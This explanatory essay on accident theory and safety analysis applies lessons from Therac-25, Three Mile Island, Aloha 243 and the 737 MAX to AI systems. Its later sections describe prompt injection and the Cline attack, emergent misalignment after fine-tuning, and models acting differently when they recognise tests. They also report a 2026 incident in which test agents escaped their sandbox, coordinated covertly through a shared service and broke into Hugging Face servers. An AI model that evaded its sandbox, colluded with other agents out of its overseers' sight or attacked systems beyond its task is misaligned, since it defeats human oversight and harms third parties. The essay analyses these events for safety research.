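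Unlike Perrow's accidents, epistemic accidents should recur, because every system built on the false belief has the same flaw. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight three months apart, and investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue only after the second. Epistemic accidents should also be more common in innovative systems, and engineers can learn a lot from them. The theory's weak point is that almost any organisation can call its mistaken belief reasonable, so a reviewer has to ask what evidence supported the belief and what evidence against it was available at the time.

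| Explanation | What investigators should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Turner: ignored signals | Warnings that somebody understood before the accident |
| Perrow: complexity and tight coupling | A new combination of small faults that is unlikely to recur |
| Leveson: flaws in design and control | A gap that an analyst could have found with the knowledge of the time |
| Downer: reasonable false beliefs | Sound evidence for the belief, and the same flaw in similar systems |

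### Therac-25: an analysis that left out software errors

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL relied more on software for this protection in the Therac-25 and decided not to reproduce all of the Therac-20's safety hardware.

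AECL drew a fault tree for the machine in March 1983, two years before the first known overdose. The company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any remaining ones from the analysis. The computer failures in the tree were apparently only those caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances. AECL gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion and, as Leveson and Turner point out, did not justify the figure. Its quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been through 2,700 hours of use. Even if no failures occurred in those hours, by the rule of three they would exclude only failure rates above about one in 900 hours.

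The Therac-20 turned out to have related software problems, but its hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries. This comparison strongly supports Leveson's argument. An analyst in 1983 might never have found the bugs, some of which depended on the exact timing of tasks that shared the computer's memory. But the analyst could have added "software gives a wrong command" to the fault tree and checked what would prevent an overdose. The analyst might have found that nothing would where AECL had removed an interlock.

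AECL took that approach after the accidents. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the company's later study again used fault trees, along with FMEA and an examination of the software. This time AECL treated any combination of software faults as a single event. If software started a problem, the analysts did not rely on software to limit it.

Turner's explanation fits what happened between the first overdose and the recall. In June 1985 a physicist at the clinic in Marietta, Georgia, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver its beam without spreading it out, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. In November a Canadian regulator asked for more hardware interlocks. In February 1986 AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred.

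Downer's explanation fits the Therac-25 accidents less well, because AECL's trust in software was not well founded. The company had little evidence for its numbers, although many engineers shared its trust, and Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that such confidence was still widespread 30 years later.

### Three Mile Island: an accident that had nearly happened before

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as its designers intended. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and more than a third of the cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed that the valve had closed. They also saw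 the water level rising in a tank connected to the reactor, so they concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. The core overheated and partly melted.

Perrow considered this a normal accident, in which several minor faults happened to coincide. They included two closed valves on the emergency water lines and a maintenance tag that hid a warning light. But an operator opened the valves after eight minutes, and the delay distracted the staff without significantly affecting the outcome.

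A more serious problem for Perrow is that much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission record gives the cause as a missing relay in the valve's control circuit. Derivan was the shift supervisor that day, and in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* he describes an event that began almost exactly like Three Mile Island. His crew also cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

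Downer, explaining Perrow's theory, writes that ten thousand identical reactors could run for a thousand years and probably never fail as Three Mile Island did. The similar failure at Davis-Besse makes that hard to accept. Perrow could reply that the two combinations of faults were different, since a missing relay held the valve open at only one plant. But this difference supports Leveson's view more than his, because many different faults could hold the valve open, and after any of them the operators might misread the rising water level in the same way. To find this flaw, an analyst needed only to ask what the operators would see if the valve failed to close.

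In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in a memo that operators at other plants might also cut off emergency cooling too soon, and he proposed new instructions. The company had not sent them out when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later. Dunn described in advance how the harm could come about, which answers the usual objection to Turner. Hopkins (2001) also concludes in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that management failures readily explain the accident.

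Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading example of a normal accident, and without it there is much less evidence that the category contains many real cases. Other accidents may fit his theory better. He never claimed that most accidents were normal, and he did not count *Challenger*, Bhopal or Chernobyl as normal accidents.

### Aloha 243: a false belief and a neglected aircraft

On 28 April 1988 an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. Downer uses this accident to argue that a failure can be simple by Perrow's standards and still be unforeseeable.

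Boeing's designers divided the fuselage skin into small panels, bordered by straps meant to redirect a crack. They expected any tear to open a flap in the skin and release the air safely. To check, engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as predicted. They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, without causing a major crack, but the Aloha aircraft failed after only 89,680 flights.

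The fuselage in that pressure test was new, properly glued and dry, whereas the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had spent those years in warm, salty air. Where the glue between overlapping sheets of skin had failed, the rivets carried a load meant for the glue, and small cracks grew from one rivet hole after another. Engineers knew about such cracks but did not think they could become dangerously long between inspections. On flight 243, a row of them suddenly joined into a crack that the straps could not stop.

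Investigators put more weight on maintenance. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and Boeing stopped making joints of this type in 1972. By 1987 airlines had found fatigue cracks at four joints along the fuselage, and Boeing advised inspecting many more. The FAA required inspections of only the pair it considered most likely to crack. A joint outside that pair failed the next year. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter from the board that investigated the accident, adds that Aloha had already found a crack in the matching joint on the other side of the fuselage.

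Fatigue depends mainly on how often the cabin is pressurised, so the number of flights between checks matters more than the number of hours. Aloha carried out its most thorough check every 15,000 flight hours, while Boeing recommended every 20,000. But Aloha's flights were short, and its aircraft made about twice as many per hour as Boeing had assumed. The aircraft therefore made about one and a half times as many flights between checks as Boeing intended (2 × 15,000/20,000).

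The checks were also poor. Five months before the accident, Aloha's inspectors examined and repaired one of the joints covered by the FAA's order but left detectable cracks in it. One of these inspectors had learned the work from a colleague who had only two hours of formal training in the technique. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but told nobody.

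The board voted 4–1 to mainly blame Aloha's maintenance, with laxity at the FAA and Boeing as contributing factors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*. Downer responds that US accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that Aloha denied its maintenance was unusual. He could make a better defence from the FAA's own account, in which engineers left the fuselage skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft because they believed any serious tear would be obvious and safe. So the false belief also made people less likely to look for cracks.

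The mistaken belief about the straps was reasonable, and it explains why a large part of the roof came off instead of a small flap opening. But the accident could have been prevented without correcting that belief, because inspectors already had the knowledge and equipment to find the corrosion and many of the cracks. Downer is right that the aviation industry did not foresee how badly the fuselage would fail, but he goes too far in claiming that the accident was not preventable.

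### Conditions for finding a flaw in time

These cases suggest five conditions for finding a structural flaw before it hurts anyone.

| Condition | Why it matters | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The documents describe the system as built | Analysts work from documents, and a drawing may show a safeguard that is missing or defective | Therac-25, which had little software documentation; Aloha, where some joints had never bonded properly |
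| The path to harm uses known mechanisms | Analysts can't trace a path through an effect that nobody knows about | Aloha, in part, because engineers did not expect small cracks to join so suddenly |
| Someone can check the assumptions behind the safety argument | Otherwise a false assumption can survive any amount of analysis | Aloha, where a realistic test needed old, corroded fuselages |
| Someone has the job of looking | Even an obvious flaw can go unnoticed if it is outside everyone's remit | Therac-25, where the 1983 analysis left out software errors |
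| The analysis covers how people really use the system | Daily use can defeat a safeguard that works on paper | Three Mile Island and Aloha |

The decisive failure with the Therac-25 was that AECL gave nobody the job of looking for dangerous software errors. Better documentation would have helped, but an analyst could have noticed the missing interlocks without it.

At Three Mile Island, the safety analysis did not match the way the plant ran. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve indicated that the valve was open. But a valve leaked slightly in daily use, so operators were used to readings near 200°F and dismissed even higher ones during the accident. Davis-Besse had revealed much of what the analysis missed, and Dunn understood it. The five conditions make it possible to find a flaw, but somebody still has to act on it.

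The Aloha accident also depended on how the aircraft was used, since the airline flew it on short trips in salty air. It is the only one of the three cases in which engineers had a well-supported belief that they could not easily have tested.

An organisation can fix most of these failures by keeping better records, assigning the work and watching how people use the system. It has much less control over whether a mechanism is known or an assumption can be checked, so flaws that involve an unknown mechanism or an untestable assumption are the most likely to stay hidden until they cause harm. The dosing system's shared weight field involves neither, because confusion between pounds and kilograms is a familiar problem and an engineer can check the safeguard with one test record.

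Three famous accidents can't show how common each kind of flaw is. Investigators wrote about them at length because they caused harm, and flaws that engineers find and fix in time rarely become famous.

### An AI flaw that is visible in the architecture

Suppose the hospital also lets the dosing agent read letters from outside clinics, open any patient's record and send email. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Someone who writes a letter that the agent will read may therefore be able to give it orders, such as to email patients' records to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

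A hospital's agent is dangerous when it reads text from people the hospital has no reason to trust, holds private data, and can send information out. An engineer can see all three in the agent's permissions.

Researchers described the problem long before anyone confirmed a serious attack. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that the hostile text could be in a web page or message that the model reads while working, and warned that attackers could use it to steal data. In June 2025 Willison named the three-part combination the "lethal trifecta". The same month Aim Security disclosed that a single email could have caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, to leak private data. Microsoft repaired the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. The disclosure showed that a widely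 used product had a flaw that could cause harm, but not that the flaw had caused any.

An early case with real victims came in February 2026, three years after Greshake's paper. An attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding tool, which installed the agent OpenClaw on users' computers without their consent. Eight days earlier, the researcher Adnan Khan had publicly described how text from strangers could lead the Cline project's own AI agent to expose the project's publishing credentials. Cline's developers had closed that route, but an exposed credential still worked. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, because copying data leaves the original in place.

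This history fits Leveson's explanation of how people can find flaws and Turner's explanation of why flaws remain. The design was documented and the mechanism was public, so a developer who released an agent with all three permissions in 2025 could have foreseen the result.

The assumption that the model will ignore a stranger's instructions is harder to check. One successful attack disproves it, but a test in which every attack fails proves little, because a real attacker can keep trying. If 3,000 test attacks all fail, the success rate could still be just under 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three. At that rate, an attacker who tries 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their chances may be better.

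Designers can avoid relying on this assumption, much as a hardware interlock would have made the Therac-25 less dependent on its software. If the agent can't send anything outside the hospital, a hostile letter can't make it send out patients' records, though the letter could still influence the doses the agent sets. The hospital also has to repeat the review whenever someone connects a new tool, because an email tool that looks harmless on its own may still complete the combination.

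### Behaviour that emerges in training

Some dangerous behaviour leaves no sign in the permissions or the surrounding code. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding examples with security weaknesses. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. Both versions had the same architecture, so comparing their architectures would not have revealed the problem.

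Researchers have proposed explanations for this result, but the mechanism is poorly understood, and they can't yet examine a planned training run and list the behaviours it will produce. An analyst can include "model acts against its instructions" in a fault tree, but can't say what would cause this or how often it would happen.

The safety argument also assumes that the model will behave in use as it did in tests, even if it recognised them as tests. This assumption is difficult to check. The hospital could document the dosing system perfectly, assign a team to examine it and study every ward where it runs, and still miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

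Downer's explanation applies better here than it does to Aloha. Developers had some reason to expect that narrow training would have narrow effects, and the experiment showed that this could be wrong. As Downer would predict, such a flaw can recur widely, because many products may run on the same model. However, after one model has shown a behaviour, developers can test the next one for it, as AISI did when it measured Astra's unauthorised attacks. A developer who skips that test can no longer claim that it was reasonable to believe the model was safe.

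Downer thinks civil aviation became reliable partly because manufacturers changed their designs slowly. They hesitated to replace aluminium with newer materials because they would lose the benefit of decades of knowledge about how aluminium cracks and ages. AI developers replace their models every few months, so what they learn from one model's failures may not apply to the next. The rest of the system can change more slowly. The hospital, for example, can keep the same independent scale and the same maximum pump rate when the vendor changes the model.

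## Which questions change once a case is confirmed?

The questions worth asking depend on how many cases people have confirmed. Before the overdose, the engineer who wrote the warning email had to persuade a manager that the shared weight field could hurt someone. Once the investigator confirms that it did, the manager has to decide whether to switch the system off that night.

| Stage | Question | How to answer it for the dosing system |
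|---|---|---|
| No confirmed case | Is there a path to harm? | Trace where the agent and the check get the weight |
| | How likely is harm? | Audit the recorded weights and run trial orders |
| | What would block it? | Put a wrong weight into a test record |
| After the first case | Did this system do it? | Compare the agent's order and the pump's log with a fresh weighing |
| | By which path? | Rerun the check with the patient's true weight |
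| | Who else is exposed? | List every ward and hospital that uses the same version |
| | May it keep running? | Compare the expected harm with and without the system |
| After several cases | Is there a common cause? | Compare the records of all the cases |
| | What is the rate? | Count the cases and the orders that could have led to one |
| | Why did the first response fail? | Find out whether staff applied the remedy and whether it covered the path |

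One confirmed case shows that a path to harm exists, so nobody can still argue from years without an accident that it doesn't. Several cases with the same cause show that the first was not a fluke. People still need to know how likely harm is and what would block it. The confirmed case gives them better evidence on both, although one failure leaves the rate very uncertain. Engineers also still have to search for paths that have not yet hurt anyone, which is easy to neglect while they are dealing with the accident.

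### The Boeing 737 MAX before the first crash

The 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling airliner, began carrying passengers in May 2017. Within two years, two had crashed, killing 346 people. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote a detailed account, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after an 18-month investigation.

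The aircraft's larger engines made it less stable in some situations, so Boeing added a program called MCAS. It pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too large an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a single faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing's engineers did ask what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. They decided that this was not dangerous enough to require a second sensor, because the pilots would stop it. That judgement depended on several assumptions:

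| Assumption | What Boeing knew or could have tested |
|---|---|
| Pilots would respond within about four seconds | In a 2012 simulator test, one of two company pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic |
| Pilots would recognise a familiar fault, a "runaway stabiliser", in which part of the tail moves on its own | A failed sensor also sets off other alarms, and Boeing did not test their combined effect |
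| Repeated activation would be no worse than a single one | In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS countering his attempts to adjust the aircraft |
| MCAS would shut down if its sensor data were faulty | An engineer had asked in December 2015 whether one failed sensor could trigger it |

Boeing mentioned the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having told the FAA, which certified the aircraft. An international review panel later found no studies to support the FAA's own guidance on reaction times. Boeing finished its analysis of sensor failures before it changed MCAS during flight testing, and did not repeat the analysis after the change. FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

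Boeing's engineers had raised the right questions years earlier, so this criticism doesn't rest only on hindsight. The company could have answered them by putting a group of airline pilots in a simulator, making the sensor fail and letting all the alarms sound at once.

### One crash and a risk estimate

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to activate more than 20 times in about six minutes.

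The FAA soon knew which system was involved. Eight days after the crash, it issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser, and it had already decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS. In early December, its staff estimated the risk to the rest of the fleet, taking the directive into account and assuming that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. They calculated that without a redesign, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. They expected the redesign by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying.

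The 15 crashes were a forecast for a fleet that never received the repair, so they overstate the risk that the FAA knowingly accepted by waiting until July. The committee's figures allow a rough estimate of that risk. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, 15 crashes work out at one for every 9,600 aircraft-years, where an aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for one year. The fleet was still small. At the rate Boeing was delivering aircraft, it would complete only about 250 aircraft-years between early December and July, which gives a 2.6% chance of a crash. At about 190 deaths per crash, that is an average of five deaths. (If the aircraft averaged only 15 years of flying within the forecast, both figures double.)

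Reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept that risk, but the FAA had little reason to trust the estimate. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 240 aircraft over 17 months. If deliveries were steady, that was one crash in about 170 aircraft-years. The FAA's forecast of one in 9,600 could be right only if the crash was very bad luck or the directive had made the aircraft more than 50 times safer.

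Nobody had tested whether the directive worked that well. If one pilot in 100 failed to respond correctly, a test of two pilots would include a failure only 2% of the time, yet one of Boeing's two pilots had failed. The comparison is imperfect, because those pilots had not read the directive and Boeing later changed MCAS, but it was a reason to run a larger test before relying on the figure. The US transport department's inspector general later found that the FAA lacked data on how pilots react to unusual situations, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*.

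Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft over the next four and a half months, which exposed more people to the risk. In November 2018 a Boeing official told a pilots' union that the software repair might take about six weeks. In February 2019 the FAA was still describing the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

### Two crashes and a failed response

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Incorrect sensor data had again triggered MCAS.

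The fleet completed about 113 aircraft-years between the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes. If the FAA's forecast was right, the chance of another crash in that time was 1.2%. If the directive made no difference and the earlier rate of one crash per 170 aircraft-years continued, the chance was about 49%. The Ethiopian crash was therefore about 40 times as likely if the directive made no difference as it was if the forecast was right.

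The directive probably failed because it relied on the same assumption as the original design. Boeing had counted on pilots to recognise the fault and stop it, and the FAA's directive after the Lion Air crash reminded them to do so. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined both fatal flights and an earlier Lion Air flight on which MCAS had activated but the crew landed safely. The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

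An organisation can avoid repeating this mistake by asking which assumption the accident disproved and whether the proposed remedy still depends on it. If the hospital responded to its overdose by reminding clerks to enter kilograms, it would still depend entirely on clerks entering every weight correctly.

### What counts as confirmation

To confirm a case, investigators need evidence that ties the incident to the system. At the hospital, they need to show that the record listed the patient's weight as 176, that he weighs 80 kilograms, and that the agent ordered a dose for the higher weight. Establishing that the overdose caused his collapse may take weeks longer. His family needs that answer, but the hospital can decide on a repair without it, because the next patient with a wrong weight faces the same overdose whether or not this one caused the collapse.

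In its explanations after the crashes, the FAA confused these two standards. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the FAA did not know the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made its risk estimate. He later wrote that the FAA had known a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down. The full investigation took a year, but the FAA needed only that finding about the sensor and MCAS to judge whether other aircraft were in danger.

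Acting before a case is confirmed can mean withdrawing a system because of collapses it didn't cause. Suppose 1% of patients collapse during an infusion because of their illness. In a year with 200,000 orders, that is about 2,000 collapses, or more than five a day, while the system causes only 12 harmful doses. A hospital that withdrew the system after every collapse could never use it. But a nurse can weigh the patient and compare the result with the record in a few minutes, and doing this after every collapse would let the hospital confirm a real case on the day it happened.

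Waiting too long is also risky, as in the three days after the Ethiopian crash. China, Britain, Germany and many other countries had grounded the aircraft by 12 March. That evening the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding it. Sawt Beirut International's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reports that FAA officials were frustrated that other countries had acted before they had data linking the two crashes. The Oregon broadcaster KTVZ reported that one FAA engineer had drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the agency's standard.

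The officials had some reason to hesitate. According to the inspector general's report, quoted by the aviation news site AVweb, the first flight data lacked the detail needed for a comparison with Lion Air. Early information about how the crew had configured the aircraft also suggested that MCAS might not be involved. On 13 March Boeing showed the FAA that the two flight paths were similar, and reported that a part from the wreckage showed the wing flaps had been retracted, the only position in which MCAS operates. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon.

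US airlines had 74 of the aircraft. Two crashes in about 283 aircraft-years is one every 140 aircraft-years, and at that rate the chance that one of the 74 would crash within three days was about 1 in 230. That is an average of 0.8 deaths, which seems a lot to risk for better data. If the suspicion had proved wrong, airlines would have lost three days of flights to a three-day pause.

But pauses can last longer than anyone intended. This grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT. An official who orders a pause on incomplete evidence should therefore say what evidence would end it. For example, on 10 March the FAA could have grounded the aircraft until investigators showed that MCAS was not involved.

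### Working out whether to stop or continue

Suppose repairing the dosing system will take three months, during which the hospital will handle 50,000 orders. At a rate of 0.00006 harmful doses per order, it should expect three harmful doses if it changes nothing. But if it withdraws the system, staff will have to set doses by hand, and they will also make mistakes.

The hospital could also keep the system running and have a nurse weigh each patient before the infusion. Of the three expected harmful doses, 2.5 come from wrong weights and 0.5 from the agent's own errors. If the nurses catch nine out of ten wrong weights, the total falls to 0.75.

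| Choice for the next three months | Expected harmful doses |
|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 3 |
| Continue, with a nurse weighing each patient | 0.75 |
| Withdraw the system, if staff make 2 harmful errors per 100,000 orders | 1 |
| Withdraw the system, if staff make 10 harmful errors per 100,000 orders | 5 |

Withdrawal is safer than continuing unchanged only if staff make fewer than 6 harmful errors per 100,000 orders, and safer than continuing with the weighing only if they make fewer than 1.5. Setting doses by hand may also delay treatment. If the delay seriously harms one patient in 10,000, that adds another five injuries. At three minutes per patient, the weighing takes 2,500 hours, or about five full-time nurses for three months.

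The weighing is also less sensitive to errors in the estimate. If wrong weights are five times as common as the hospital thinks, continuing unchanged would cause 13 harmful doses, and continuing with the weighing fewer than two. This matters after a single case, when nobody knows the rate well. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found gaps in the FAA's guidance on using such estimates in decisions, including how to allow for uncertainty. The FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 estimate with the National Academies panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

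Repairs often take longer than planned, and every extra month without the weighing means another harmful dose. Boeing's official had spoken of about six weeks, but the FAA did not lift the grounding until November 2020. Permission to continue should therefore expire on the date promised for the repair, so that someone has to decide again using whatever the hospital has learned.

The decision also depends on who is making it. One hospital expects three harmful doses, but the vendor should expect 120 if 40 similar hospitals use the system. The vendor can let existing customers keep using the system but stop adding new ones. If Boeing had paused deliveries after the Lion Air crash, the fleet would have flown about a quarter less before the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

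These decisions are easier if people agree on the procedure beforehand. The inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent safety decisions such as grounding a fleet, according to the security news site HSToday. The hospital could likewise specify who can suspend the system at night and what evidence that person needs.

### Who should have to prove what?

Before any accident, someone who wants to stop the use of a design usually has to show that it is dangerous, which is reasonable when most warnings concern safe designs. After a confirmed case, there is a good argument that the operator should have to show that continued use is safe. The operator has the records, the code and the means to run tests, which patients and passengers lack. The operator also benefits from continued use, while other people bear most of the risk.

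In its statement of 12 March 2019, the FAA left the burden of proof on those who wanted the aircraft grounded, noting that no other country's aviation authority had supplied data that would justify action. By then the aircraft type had crashed twice in less than five months, and authorities elsewhere considered that enough to ground it until someone explained the crashes.

The main objection to requiring proof of safety after a first confirmed case is that the operator may be unable to provide it. The hospital would need about 50,000 clean orders just to show that the rate of harmful doses is no higher than 0.00006, and it can't collect them while the system is switched off. Any widely used system will probably harm someone eventually, so regulators who demanded such proof after every first case would remove useful systems and leave people with alternatives that might be worse. The rule would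 also give operators a reason not to confirm their first case.

The objection is strong if the operator must prove that the whole system is safe, but much weaker if the operator must show only that the known failure can't happen again in the same way. An engineer can show this for the dosing system with a single test record. If the hospital wants to keep using the system before the repair, it can have an engineer put wrong weights in practice records and test whether nurses catch them.

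After the Lion Air crash, Boeing could have been required to show that pilots who had read the directive would respond in time with all the alarms sounding. By the rule of three, it would have needed about 300 trials without a failure to support the FAA's figure of one failure in 100. That is a large programme, but feasible for a manufacturer with its own simulators. A few early failures would have shown that the figure was wrong.

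European law similarly shifts some responsibility. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before sale and throughout a system's life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. California's law, by contrast, also covers some cases in which an advanced model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. European authorities may order a recall within seven days of a report. The European Commission announced draft guidance in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Under that draft, a provider must tell the authorities before making changes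 that could affect the investigation, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. An amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) moved the start of the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the rules on compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software, that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume the defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If the patient's lawyers prove that the shared field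 is a defect, the vendor may therefore have to show that it did not cause the overdose, for example with a log in which the weight was right. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that defence would fail for a flaw that an engineer could find by reading the code. Earlier cases can also help a claimant. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the device itself was faulty, according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*.

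### Looking beyond the last accident

After one confirmed case, engineers can carry out an extent-of-condition review, a search for the same flaw in other systems and for earlier cases that went unnoticed. They have to decide how broadly to define the flaw. The hospital could search for:

- **The same error:** weights in pounds in the records of other patients.
- **The same field:** weights that are wrong for any reason, including ones that have gone out of date.
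- **The same design:** any check that gets its information from the same source as the program it is checking, such as a patient's allergies or kidney function.

The narrowest search should come first because it is quick and might protect a patient that evening. Only the broadest search would find the same weakness in a similar allergy check.

The hospital should also search past orders, as OpenAI did with its agents' earlier activity in 2026. Suppose the dosing system had handled 100,000 orders before the patient collapsed. At the estimated rates, wrong weights would have caused about five harmful doses and the agent's own errors about one. An engineer can look for sudden jumps in patients' recorded weights, then compare the doses given at those times with what happened to the patients. If the search confirms four more cases, the hospital can begin asking about rates and common causes without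 waiting for another injury. If it finds none, the estimate may be too high, or staff may have overwritten the wrong weights when they corrected them.

After the Lion Air crash, an obvious place to start a search of this kind was the earlier flight on which MCAS had activated and the crew had landed safely. Two crews had faced the same fault and one had crashed, which gave the FAA an early reason to doubt that 99 pilots in 100 would handle it correctly.

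Even a thorough review can miss dangers that have nothing to do with the flaw that prompted it. While the 737 MAX was grounded, Boeing and regulators found many other problems:

| Problem | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Another fault in the flight control software | A runaway stabiliser without any involvement of MCAS |
| Electrical wires too close together in about 12 places | Damage that could stop pilots from moving the stabiliser electrically |
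| Damaged shielding on some engine panels | Loss of engine power or misleading engine readings |
| Rags, tools and other debris in about half of roughly 400 undelivered aircraft that Boeing inspected | A safety hazard in the fuel tanks |

The software fault shows most clearly why preparing only for a repeat of the last accident is not enough. It could have moved the tail in the same dangerous way by a different path, so an engineer who checked only MCAS would have missed it. The other problems are weaker evidence that the 737 MAX was an unusually bad design. Inspectors will probably find defects in any airliner they examine for 18 months, and two further problems from the same period, weakened wing parts and unapproved sensors, also affected the older 737 NG.

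At the hospital, printing "kg" on the admission form would prevent many errors from weights written in pounds, but it would not help a patient who has lost 30 kilograms since admission. Giving the check its own scale would address both problems. About 95% of the remaining harmful doses would then come from the agent's own errors, which played no part in the accident. The agent could also keep proposing doses without limit after each rejection, so the hospital should repeat its original hazard analysis and also repair the flaw that hurt the patient.

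## What did the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about both kinds of study?

On 5 July 2026, engineers at OpenAI found that AI agents they were testing had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the service and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. Four days later, agents in the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have since published long accounts, so readers can compare what people could have predicted with what investigators established afterwards.

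### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent gets a target program and has to use one particular weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI ran the test without the filters its products use to block hacking, to measure the most its models could do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But all the agents got software packages from one shared service, and some found unintended ways to use it to leave messages for other agents and to reach the internet.

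According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

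METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, then sent three people to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated through the package service, about 700 of which had joined the attack.

### Which warnings supported a prediction?

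OpenAI traced the first unexpected file that an agent wrote to the package service back to 20 April. Clearer signs followed.

| Date | Event | Who noticed at the time, as far as OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the package service, asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody |
| 13 May | An agent looks for the same file with a Hugging Face login token that was exposed online | Nobody |
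| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | One internal team, which sees an agent doing so |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents causes an outage, and responders find that agents have administrator access | Incident responders, who rebuild the service |

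The Axios headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate, but different people at OpenAI saw different signs, and hindsight bias makes it easy to imagine that one person saw them all.

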